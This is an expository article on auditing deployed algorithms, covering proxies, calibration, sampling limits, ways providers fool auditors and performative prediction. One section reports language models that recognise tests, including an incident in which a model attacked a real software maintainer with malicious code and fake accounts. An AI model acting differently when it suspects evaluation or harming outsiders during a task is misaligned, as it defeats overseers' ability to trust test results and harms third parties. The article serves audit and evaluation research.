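# Verifying whether deployed algorithms achieve their stated purpose

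## What it means to check an algorithm against its stated purpose

An algorithm audit is a structured check of an automated system against a claim or a standard. These systems sort job applications, rank social media posts, flag hospital patients for attention and choose households for public help. The organisation that runs a system, its operator, usually says what real-world result it is meant to achieve, such as better hires or fewer deaths. That result is the system's stated purpose. An algorithm can do everything its makers programmed it to do without achieving that purpose, so auditors have to know which claim they are testing.

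Other industries have long had auditors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the example of American cars. One federal agency enforces safety standards, another checks the fuel economy figures that manufacturers disclose, and outside testers check the claims that manufacturers make to win customers. Algorithm auditing is newer. In 2022, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, published *Auditing algorithms*. It described a market with few specific rules outside sectors such as health and aviation, which auditors could enter without any assurance of their quality. Audits had still found problems. For example, Australia's competition regulator inspected the hotel site Trivago and found that its ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates.

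### Four claims about one hospital alert

A hypothetical hospital alert system reads each ward patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results every hour. It estimates the chance that the patient will need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within a day, and pages a nurse if the estimate passes 10 percent. The hospital bought the system to reduce deaths. Deaths on the wards are few and hard to predict, so the model predicts transfers, which the hospital already records. The transfer is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that an algorithm predicts or maximises in place of its stated purpose.

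Someone who says that a hospital alert works may mean only that the software meets its specification. Engineers can check that by feeding it made-up patient records and seeing whether it sends a page at an estimated risk of 11 percent but not at 9. The alert can pass this test and still give wrong risk estimates. For example, the supplier may have fitted the model to records from a large city hospital, while doctors at the smaller hospital using the alert send patients to intensive care later.

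Even if the estimates are accurate, the number of deaths may not change, because nurses may have already noticed the patients the alert flags, be too busy to come, or have no treatment that would change the course of the illness. Showing that an algorithm accurately predicts the proxy therefore does not show that it improves the result.

Even if deaths do fall, the hospital may still have broken a rule. European data protection law requires an impact assessment before an organisation begins high-risk processing of personal data, and a hospital that skipped the assessment is in breach however many patients the alert saves. Nor does compliance guarantee that the alert works, since a hospital can complete all the required paperwork and still run software that, after last month's update, reads Fahrenheit as Celsius.

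Each claim needs different evidence. The DRCF distinguishes governance audits, which review policies and documents, from technical audits, which examine code, data and method, and empirical audits, which work from inputs and outputs. It describes empirical audits as measuring a system's effects, but most of the methods it lists, such as running a test dataset or opening accounts that pose as customers, record outputs. The news organisation ProPublica, one of its examples, went further by comparing a tool's predictions of reoffending with what happened over two years. Even this comparison tests only the accuracy of the predictions. The hospital bought the alert to keep patients alive, so checking whether it achieves its purpose means measuring survival, not just whether it pages a nurse.

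### Ranking and calibration

Accuracy has two parts. *Calibration* (2019), a paper on medical prediction models, distinguishes discrimination from calibration. Discrimination means that patients who go on to have the event get higher risk estimates than those who do not. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

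A model can do well on one and terribly on the other. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* imagines predicted risks of 7 and 1 percent where the observed frequencies are 70 and 10 percent. Put those figures into the hospital. The alert gives 100 patients a risk of 7 percent and another 100 a risk of 1 percent; 70 of the first hundred and 10 of the second go to intensive care. That makes 80 patients with a transfer and 120 without, and 80 × 120 = 9,600 ways to pair one with the other. In 6,300 pairs the transferred patient has the higher score, in 3,000 the scores tie, and in 300 the order is wrong:

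AUROC = (6,300 + 0.5 × 3,000) / 9,600 ≈ 0.81

The guide rates an AUROC of 0.74 as good, but this model predicted 8 transfers where there were 80, and its alert never pages anyone because no score reaches the 10 percent threshold. Multiplying every score by ten would fully correct the calibration without changing the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Conversely, a model that gave all 200 patients a risk of 40 percent would match the overall frequency of transfers but have an AUROC of 0.5.

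For medical models, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends assessing AUROC and calibration, as well as clinical utility, which is whether the model leads to better decisions on average. AUROC and calibration describe how well a model predicts its target, so both can be excellent even when the target is a poor stand-in for the model's purpose.

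### The care-management algorithm

The best-known case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that health systems use to choose patients for care management, which provides dedicated nurses, extra appointments and closer coordination for people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The tool's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

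The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for the programme and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score did not use race as an input, and as a forecast of cost it performed almost the same for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

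At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The algorithm used cost as a proxy for health need, and an accurate forecast of cost understated Black patients' need because they generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Barriers to reaching care and lower trust in the health system are probably among the reasons for this difference.

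To measure the gap in health between Black and White patients at the cut-off, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a list without it. They swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents that rise as what a closer measure of need would have achieved, which is right only for a measure that closed the gap entirely. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained actual replacement models that differed only in their target. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent for a model of total cost, 21.0 percent for a model of avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7 percent for a model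 of chronic conditions, nearly twice the share under total cost.

Cost had some merit as a target, because the programmes exist partly to save money and an actuaries' review of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other kinds of spending, such as primary care. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same score, from 48,772 to 7,758.

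The programme's purpose is to help patients, so ideally it would enrol those who stand to benefit most. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and then use cost as a proxy for sickness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that cost was a faulty proxy for sickness, but they kept sickness as a proxy for benefit. Comparing scores with diagnoses cannot show whether the sickest patients gain the most from extra nursing, which is a separate causal question.

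### Judging by effects

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue from fifteen years of applied work in government that people should judge a model by its effects in the world, compared with what the organisation does now, whether that is a manual rule, an informal habit or nothing. A model that beats current practice is therefore useful even if it is far from perfect. They also call overall measures such as the AUROC noise for an organisation with limited resources, which needs to know how well the model performs among the few cases it can act on. The care-management study shows that the algorithm passed over sicker patients, but it falls short of their standard because it does not compare the algorithm's selections with the patients doctors would have picked without a score.

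Checking an algorithm against its purpose is difficult because someone must first choose which effects count. Suppose the hospital alert prevents deaths by pulling nurses towards flagged patients, while everyone else on the ward waits longer for pain relief. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the waiting matters, which mortality figures don't measure. De Unánue and Sobrino acknowledge that the choice of objective is political and write that it belongs to the people with a stake in the system. Ragnedda and Ruiu use the same point to criticise audits. They describe the care-management model as "competently predicting the wrong thing", and argue that auditors who start after an institution has fixed its objective may simply certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives were considered and why the proxy represents the goal.

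This objection limits what a check against the stated purpose can establish, but the check is still useful. Once an operator has said that an alert is meant to reduce deaths, people who disagree about the value of nurses' time can still agree on whether it does, because that is a question of fact. Evidence that the alert reduces deaths does not show that the hospital chose the right goal.

### Auditors and access

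The choice of auditor affects both what an audit can find and who believes it. Internal auditors work for the organisation whose system they examine. External auditors neither built nor operate the system; they may be regulators, researchers, journalists or hired firms. Cen and Alur use "external" only for hired firms, whose contract with the organisation typically sets the audit's scope, and call the others third-party auditors. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the public and other outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. Independent audits are scarce, though. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems built from several connected parts, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over 66 percent were concepts or proposals.

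The other variable is access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the levels:

- Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes on the way to an output), and lets the auditor retrain it.
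- Outside-the-box access covers the surroundings: documentation, source code, training data, details of deployment and the developer's own test results.

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to both crash-testing it and inspecting every component. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit because it produces evidence about the actual model in use.

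Being able to query an algorithm, or even inspect its weights, may not be enough to check it against its purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the disparity because they knew the algorithm's target, which is outside-the-box information, and because they could link each score to later diagnoses and laboratory results. An auditor who could only submit invented insurance histories would have seen the scores but not how sick real patients with those scores were, and access to the weights would not have changed that. Outsiders seldom get such patient records. The DRCF heard that operators were reluctant to cooperate and that auditors who collected data from websites themselves risked legal sanction.

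### Scale and influence

Scale is one of two obstacles that even a well-placed auditor faces. The DRCF notes that the only way to know exactly what a machine-learning system will do in all circumstances is to try every possible input, which nobody can do. A patient alert with just thirty yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible input combinations. Auditors therefore test a sample, which can estimate average performance well but often misses rare failures. If a tool applied to 200 million people mishandles one case in 10,000, it mishandles 20,000 people, and a random sample of 1,000 cases will contain none of them about nine times in ten.

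The system can also change while the auditor is sampling it. Operators retrain some models weekly or even daily, and the old performance figures may no longer apply after each retraining. Some models retrain on a user's own device, so two people with the same app have models that behave differently. Many systems are also chains of components. Cen and Alur describe a hiring tool that sorts applicants into job categories, sends each category to its own algorithm, produces a score and then applies a cut-off. Each part can pass its own test even when a sorting error at the start sends good candidates to the wrong algorithm.

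The other obstacle is that the system influences the data people use to judge it. Suppose the hospital alert gives a patient a 60 percent risk, a nurse comes at once, and the treatment works. The patient never goes to intensive care, so the alert counts as a false alarm. If the alert instead makes a cautious doctor order an unnecessary transfer, it counts as a correct prediction. Researchers call this effect of predictions on outcomes performativity, and it also affects the next version of the model. De Unánue and Sobrino describe a loop in which a model informs decisions, the decisions change the world, and the model is retrained on the resulting data.

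Obermeyer and colleagues had to check whether the programme itself had distorted their comparison. The hospital used the score to allocate places in the programme, so if the programme had quickly made its patients healthier, the highest scores would have looked too high. They ran several tests to rule out a large effect of this kind, and the programme had enrolled only 1.3 percent of the sample, which limited its influence. By contrast, a hospital that pages a nurse about every high-risk patient has almost no high-risk patients unaffected by the alert, so its records cannot show directly what would have happened without it.

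## What an auditor's queries can and cannot prove

An auditor who cannot try every input has to work from a sample. Suppose the auditor picks n cases at random from those an algorithm has handled, and a share p of them turn out to be failures, however the auditor defines failure. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's failure rate and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

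If an auditor finds 50 failures in 1,000 random cases, the estimated failure rate is 5 percent, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval, about two standard errors each way, runs from 3.6 to 6.4 percent. The total number of cases the system handles hardly affects this precision, so 1,000 random cases give about as precise an estimate for a system with a billion users as for one with a hundred thousand. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

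The formula does not work when the sample contains no failures, because it then gives an error of zero. The auditor can instead calculate the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. If the system fails at rate p, n independent random trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 1,000 trials without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above 0.3 percent.

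Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and a single failure among them raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. If a doctor needs one minute to judge each case, 3 million cases take 50,000 hours. A system that fails once in a million decisions and makes a billion decisions a day still fails 1,000 times daily.

Comparing groups of people is expensive too. Suppose the hospital alert gets 10 percent of men's cases wrong and 12 percent of women's. The auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of finding this one (the power). The number of people needed in each group is

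n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

If the rates were 10 and 11 percent, the auditor would need about 14,700 people per group. If one group makes up only 1 percent of patients, a random sample has to contain 380,000 patients to include 3,800 from that group. An auditor who compares ten groups with one another makes 45 comparisons, and at the 5 percent significance level should expect about two false alarms even if the groups are identical. The usual correction divides the 5 percent by 45, which raises the requirement to about 8,200 people per group, or 82,000 in all.

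Finding a failure takes much less work than ruling one out. One wrong answer proves that the system can fail, and an auditor can search for one by testing the inputs most likely to cause trouble. The results of such a search don't show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

### Real use and later updates

These bounds hold only for cases drawn the way the auditor drew them. Suppose the alert misses 2 percent of deteriorating patients by day and 20 percent at night, when nurses take fewer readings. A test set with 90 percent daytime cases gives a miss rate of 3.8 percent. If half of real cases occur at night, the true rate is 11 percent. A larger test set with the same mixture would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

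In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be. They divided a collection of online comments among 20 simulated auditors, who all tested the same language model as a detector of toxic comments. Each auditor estimated the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in how often they get a particular decision. Here, the groups were comments about two religions, and the decision was to flag a comment as toxic. When the auditors held similar mixtures of comments, the middle 90 percent of their estimates spanned 0.14. When the mixtures differed strongly, they spanned 1.81, out of a possible 2, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction.

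An update can invalidate the results of a large test. Suppose an alert makes no errors in 3 million trials, and its supplier then releases a version that decides one case in 1,000 differently. If all the changed decisions are wrong, the failure rate is now about one in 1,000, a thousand times the upper limit the auditor had established. An auditor who can run old cases through both versions can estimate the share of changed decisions and focus on checking those, but only if someone announces the update. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

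### How a provider can cheat

So far we have assumed that the auditor samples the same system everyone else uses. In audit manipulation, the audited party gives the auditor different answers from those the system gives ordinary users. Researchers call this fairwashing when the aim is to hide discrimination.

A company can mislead an auditor by supplying a biased sample of real records. Suppose a lender has approved 6,000 of 10,000 men and 4,000 of 10,000 women, and a regulator asks for a sample of its decisions. The lender picks 500 approvals and 500 refusals for each sex. Every record is genuine, but the sample shows the same approval rate for men and women. The lender can also choose records so that ages and incomes match those of all applicants, and a regulator who checks those figures will find nothing odd. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara described such "stealthily biased sampling" in 2020.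 It fails if the regulator draws the sample or knows the overall approval rates.

A lender can also give a fair-looking explanation for unfair decisions. It fits many simple rules to its model's decisions, discards any that mention sex or an obvious stand-in for it, and presents the remaining rule that agrees with the model most often. "Refuse anyone with less than two years in their current job" might match 90 percent of decisions. A woman who gets that explanation can confirm that she changed jobs last year, but she cannot see that the model approved men who had done the same. An auditor would have to compare the rule with the full set of decisions and look at the 10 percent where they disagree.

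Changing the answers to the audit itself may be the easiest method. The auditor often announces the audit or sends queries through a separate interface, so the provider knows which queries to treat differently. It runs them through its real model, works out the gap the auditor would find, and changes just enough answers to bring the gap within the limit. Its users go on getting the old decisions. Godinot and colleagues prove that the number of changes needed is at least

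(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, a provider with a gap of 15 percentage points between the two groups can pass a 5-point limit by changing 20 answers, because every two changed answers hide one point. If the audit includes only 40 women, changing four of the answers about them hides the same ten points.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its Ad Library, a public, searchable database of advertisements on its platforms. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' search results therefore made scams look rarer on the platform than they were.

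The best-known precedent comes from car emissions tests, which laboratories run on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide that could detect the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software let the emissions controls work fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

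Repeating the laboratory test any number of times would not have exposed the software, because each test would have triggered it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads.

### Checking against something the provider does not control

The road test worked because it gave the researchers a second source of evidence. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies on one interface under the provider's control cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness limit, however many queries the auditor sends, because a fair model could have given the same answers.

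They propose comparing the audit answers with a trusted source, such as the decisions that ordinary users see. The two sources seldom match exactly. For example, the audit interface may record each person's sex while the public website shows only names, so the auditor has to guess sex from the name. Some guesses will be wrong, which creates mismatches even if the provider is honest. Suppose the guesses are right 94.2 percent of the time and the auditor checks 127 cases. An honest provider would produce about 7 mismatches on average, and 13 or more only about 3 percent of the time, so the auditor can treat 13 or more as evidence of manipulation. By the paper's formula, this test detects a provider that alters a tenth of its answers about 94 percent of the time, and one that alters a twentieth about 54 percent of the time. In an experiment on census data with the same accuracy and number of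 checks, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues detected manipulation 70 percent of the time.

The guarantee requires the auditor to measure independently how accurately sex can be guessed from names. If the provider can persuade the auditor that these guesses are wrong 15 percent of the time, 19 mismatches look normal. The guarantee also fails if the provider can recognise the auditor on the public website.

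Sometimes the auditor cannot observe the real decisions but knows what correct ones look like. A regulator checking a content moderation system, for instance, might have a set of posts that any reasonable filter should allow. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) has the auditor collect such labelled cases and set a limit on the errors an honest provider would make. A provider that changes its answers to look fair usually makes them less accurate, and the auditor can detect this when the errors exceed the limit.

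The labelled cases have to stay private. The paper proves that a provider that knows them can always find answers fair and accurate enough to pass, if passing honestly is possible. Even with private cases, the chance of detection depends on how far the correct answers are from fair ones. If the correct answers already meet the fairness test, the provider can move its answers towards fairness without moving them away from the truth, and the chance of detection is zero. Detection becomes nearly certain as the nearest fair set of answers approaches the error limit. These results assume that an honest provider's model always stays within that limit. In practice, an honest provider with a bad model might exceed it, and the auditor would accuse the provider of cheating.

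### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the provider does not know which answers the auditor will read. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading a database entry without the database's owner learning which one was read.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider records its model's decision on every candidate and gives the auditor a cryptographic digest, which would expose any later change.
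3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of the candidates and retrieves only those decisions.
4. The auditor calculates the gap, and also checks some planted cases for which it already has the real answers from another source.

The computing cost is small: a retrieval from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds. The provider never has to reveal its model.

In simulations, Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a provider would have to change to hide half of an existing gap. In reoffending data with a racial gap of 16 percentage points, the provider had to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 in the oblivious one. With 50 planted cases, the chance of catching the provider rose from 68 to 90 percent. In a hate speech dataset where the smaller language group made up 8 percent of cases, it rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

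The fourfold increase in changed answers, from 39 to 156, overstates the gain. The candidate set was twice as large as the audit sample, so doubling the changes alters the same share of answers. The other doubling occurs because the provider doesn't know which candidates will be sampled. If it reduces the gap among all candidates exactly to the limit, the gap in a random sample will exceed the limit about half the time. To be safe, the provider has to overcorrect, which in these simulations meant erasing the gap entirely. A provider willing to accept an even chance of failing could alter the same share of answers as before and would be no easier to catch.

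The provider also knows the candidate set, so it could answer the whole set with a fairer model than the one its customers get. Only the planted cases could expose the switch. An oblivious audit therefore still needs some outside knowledge of how the real system behaves.

### Dishonest auditors

A single auditor has difficulty assembling a large, representative sample because hospitals and employers cannot freely share their records. Several auditors could each test a system on their own records and share only the totals. To measure a demographic parity gap, each needs to report only how many cases it submitted from each of the two groups and how many from each group received the decision in question. Adding up these counts gives the same result that one auditor would get with all the records.

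An auditor colluding with the provider can invent the counts it reports. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 honest auditors testing a language model with a true gap of 23 percentage points. Adding two dishonest auditors brought the combined estimate within the range that counts as fair. Discarding unusual reports is a poor defence, because an honest auditor, such as a hospital with unusual patients, also sends unusual reports.

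Their alternative, Auditopus, compares each auditor's reports with its earlier ones. The audit runs in rounds with a fixed number of queries per auditor, so no auditor can dominate the total with one large report. An honest auditor draws from the same records every time, so its rates stay fairly steady, while the simulated dishonest auditor keeps adjusting its numbers to cancel out the honest ones. Each new report gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)², where S is its largest deviation from that auditor's history in standard deviations. A report that deviates by three standard deviations gets one-sixteenth of the full weight. In the experiments, no model with a large or moderate gap passed as fair, even when 49 percent of the auditors were dishonest. Verdicts on models close to the limit were harder to protect, since a small shift can change them.

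The scheme assumes that the auditors know one another's identities, that the cheats do not coordinate, and that the provider cannot tell audit queries from normal traffic. Because it tests for consistency rather than honesty, a cheat that invented one plausible set of rates and kept to it would attract little suspicion.

These defences all use a system's outputs, but Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that access to a model's internals was decisive for detecting manipulated answers.

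### Language models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but a large language model can start to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it. This can happen because tests often look different from real use and the model has learned to respond to such differences. Hiding the audit from the company does not help if the model can still detect it.

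The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem while investigating an accident. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, a simulated network to break into, and left the model connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model tried to attack a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

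The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But in the reasoning they produce before acting, the later models wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not confidently tell whether the later models are better behaved or better at noticing when they are being tested.

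A model's suspicions can bias a test in either direction. It may look worse than it is if it thinks its surroundings are fake and attacks people it would otherwise leave alone, or better if it thinks its conduct is being graded and holds back. In 89 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning invented results, and in 32 percent it tried to deliver malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated, as Mythos 5 did with a real maintainer it attacked.

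Asking the model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. In replays of the original incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs where they included all 16 pieces and let it carry on with the task.

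Recognising a test would do no harm if a model behaved the same whether or not it thought it was being tested. Anthropic reports that awareness of a test influenced Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. One way to measure this would be to run the same tasks with stronger and weaker hints that they are tests and compare the results.

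Unless an auditor has measured whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the 3/n rule can count only the tests it did not recognise. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure but recognised 900 of them, and in deployment it rarely thinks anyone is testing it. Only the other 100 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in deployment is about 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Even that limit assumes that the 100 tests resemble real use and that the auditor can tell which tests the model recognised, although a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. If it recognised all 1,000, the results set no limit on how often it fails when it thinks the situation is real.

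## How predictions change the outcomes they are judged by

An auditor who obtains the deployed system's actual predictions must still compare them with later outcomes, which the predictions may have changed. Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in economics in 1928, arguing that statistics and economic theory alone could not forecast the economy because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the result.

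Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a forecast can come true even when publishing it changes the outcome. If forecasts and outcomes both range from 0 to 1, and a small change in the published forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast comes true after publication. If a forecast of 0 leads to an outcome above 0, and a forecast of 1 leads to an outcome below 1, the outcome must cross from above the forecast to below it somewhere in between, and the two are equal where they cross.

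More than one possible forecast may be self-fulfilling, and some may lead to much worse outcomes than others. If depositors will withdraw their money when a bank is forecast to fail, but leave it there when the bank is forecast to survive, either forecast will be accurate.

### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person. In the paper, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ, including which kinds of people appear in the data and how often each kind has the outcome. Standard theory assumes that this distribution is fixed, but here it depends on which model is deployed.

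A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a case z. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ affects both the predictions and the data, an operator can lower this risk by predicting the existing data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the data to make it easier to predict, which they call steering.

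A model is performatively stable if, once it is deployed, no other model has a lower loss on the resulting data, so retraining on those data gives the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

An operator can check stability by retraining the model on data it already has and seeing whether the model improves. To check optimality, the operator would need to know what data every alternative model would produce, and it can usually learn that only by deploying them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models generate give no reason to change them.

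### When retraining settles

Operators usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the theory, each round finds the model with the lowest loss on the data produced by the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three constants are:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one into the other.
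- β, the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. It is the least curvature the loss can have, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.

The proof compares two deployed models before and after one round of retraining. If the models start a distance d apart, the data they give rise to differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Since the slope changes by at least γ for every unit the parameters move, the models that best fit the two sets of data are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the models closer together, wherever they started.

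Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A road would behave like this if drivers avoided it when the forecast chance of a jam was 50 percent or more and crowded onto it otherwise. After a jam, the retrained model predicts another, so drivers stay away and the road is clear. After the next retraining, the model predicts a clear road, so drivers return and cause another jam.

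The theorem is hard to apply to a real system. An operator seldom knows ε, because measuring it means deploying different models and watching the results. The loss functions of neural networks generally lack the curvature that the proof requires. The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but a borrower who defaulted at last year's interest rate has a damaged credit record this year. Later researchers have extended the theory to systems where past deployments affect current data.

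### A calibrated lender

Suppose a lender gives every applicant the same predicted probability of default, θ, and charges more interest when θ is higher. Higher payments push some borrowers into default, so the true default rate is 0.1 + 0.5θ. The lender begins by predicting 0, and 10 percent of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 0.10, which raises interest rates, and 15 percent default. The next predictions are 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875. They settle at 0.2, where 20 percent of borrowers default, as predicted.

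The lender measures its error as (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a borrower who defaults and 0 for one who repays. For this error, β and γ both equal 2, and ε is 0.5, so εβ/γ is 0.5. The distance to the stable prediction therefore halves each round, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05.

An auditor who now compares predictions with outcomes will find perfect calibration. The performative risk, however, is

PR(θ) = (0.1 + 0.5θ)(1 − θ)² + (0.9 − 0.5θ)θ² = 0.1 + 0.3θ

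At the stable prediction of 0.2, the risk is 0.16. A prediction of 0 is miscalibrated, because 10 percent of borrowers still default, but it lowers the risk to 0.10 and halves the number of defaults. Calibration after deployment shows that the predictions match the outcomes the lender now gets, but not that the model serves a stated purpose such as making loans that people can repay.

An auditor who compared the two models on the lender's existing records would choose the wrong one. On data collected while θ was 0.2, predicting 0 has a loss of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the model in use. The loss from predicting 0 falls to 0.10 only after the lender deploys that prediction and defaults decline.

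Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have weak effects. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For this lender, L is 1 and the bound is 0.5, which is loose because predictions can only range from 0 to 1.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even lead to the worst possible model. Suppose interest rates affect borrowers more strongly, so that the default rate is 0.1 + 0.8θ. The performative risk is then 0.1 + 0.6θ − 0.6θ². Retraining settles at θ = 0.5, where half of all borrowers default and the risk reaches its maximum of 0.25.

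A prediction of 0 would reduce the expected squared error to 0.10, but so would a prediction of 1, which makes 90 percent of borrowers default. Both are performatively optimal by that measure, because the lender can make its borrowers predictable either by preventing most of them from defaulting or by causing most of them to default. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, note that a loss function can also reward good outcomes. The lender would then have to decide which outcomes are good and how much accuracy to give up for them.

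The theory also leaves out the option of using no model. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that the effect of deployment is undefined without this option. If 12 percent of borrowers defaulted when loan officers set the interest rates, the calibrated model raised the default rate by eight percentage points. Comparing models only with one another would not reveal that increase.

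### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

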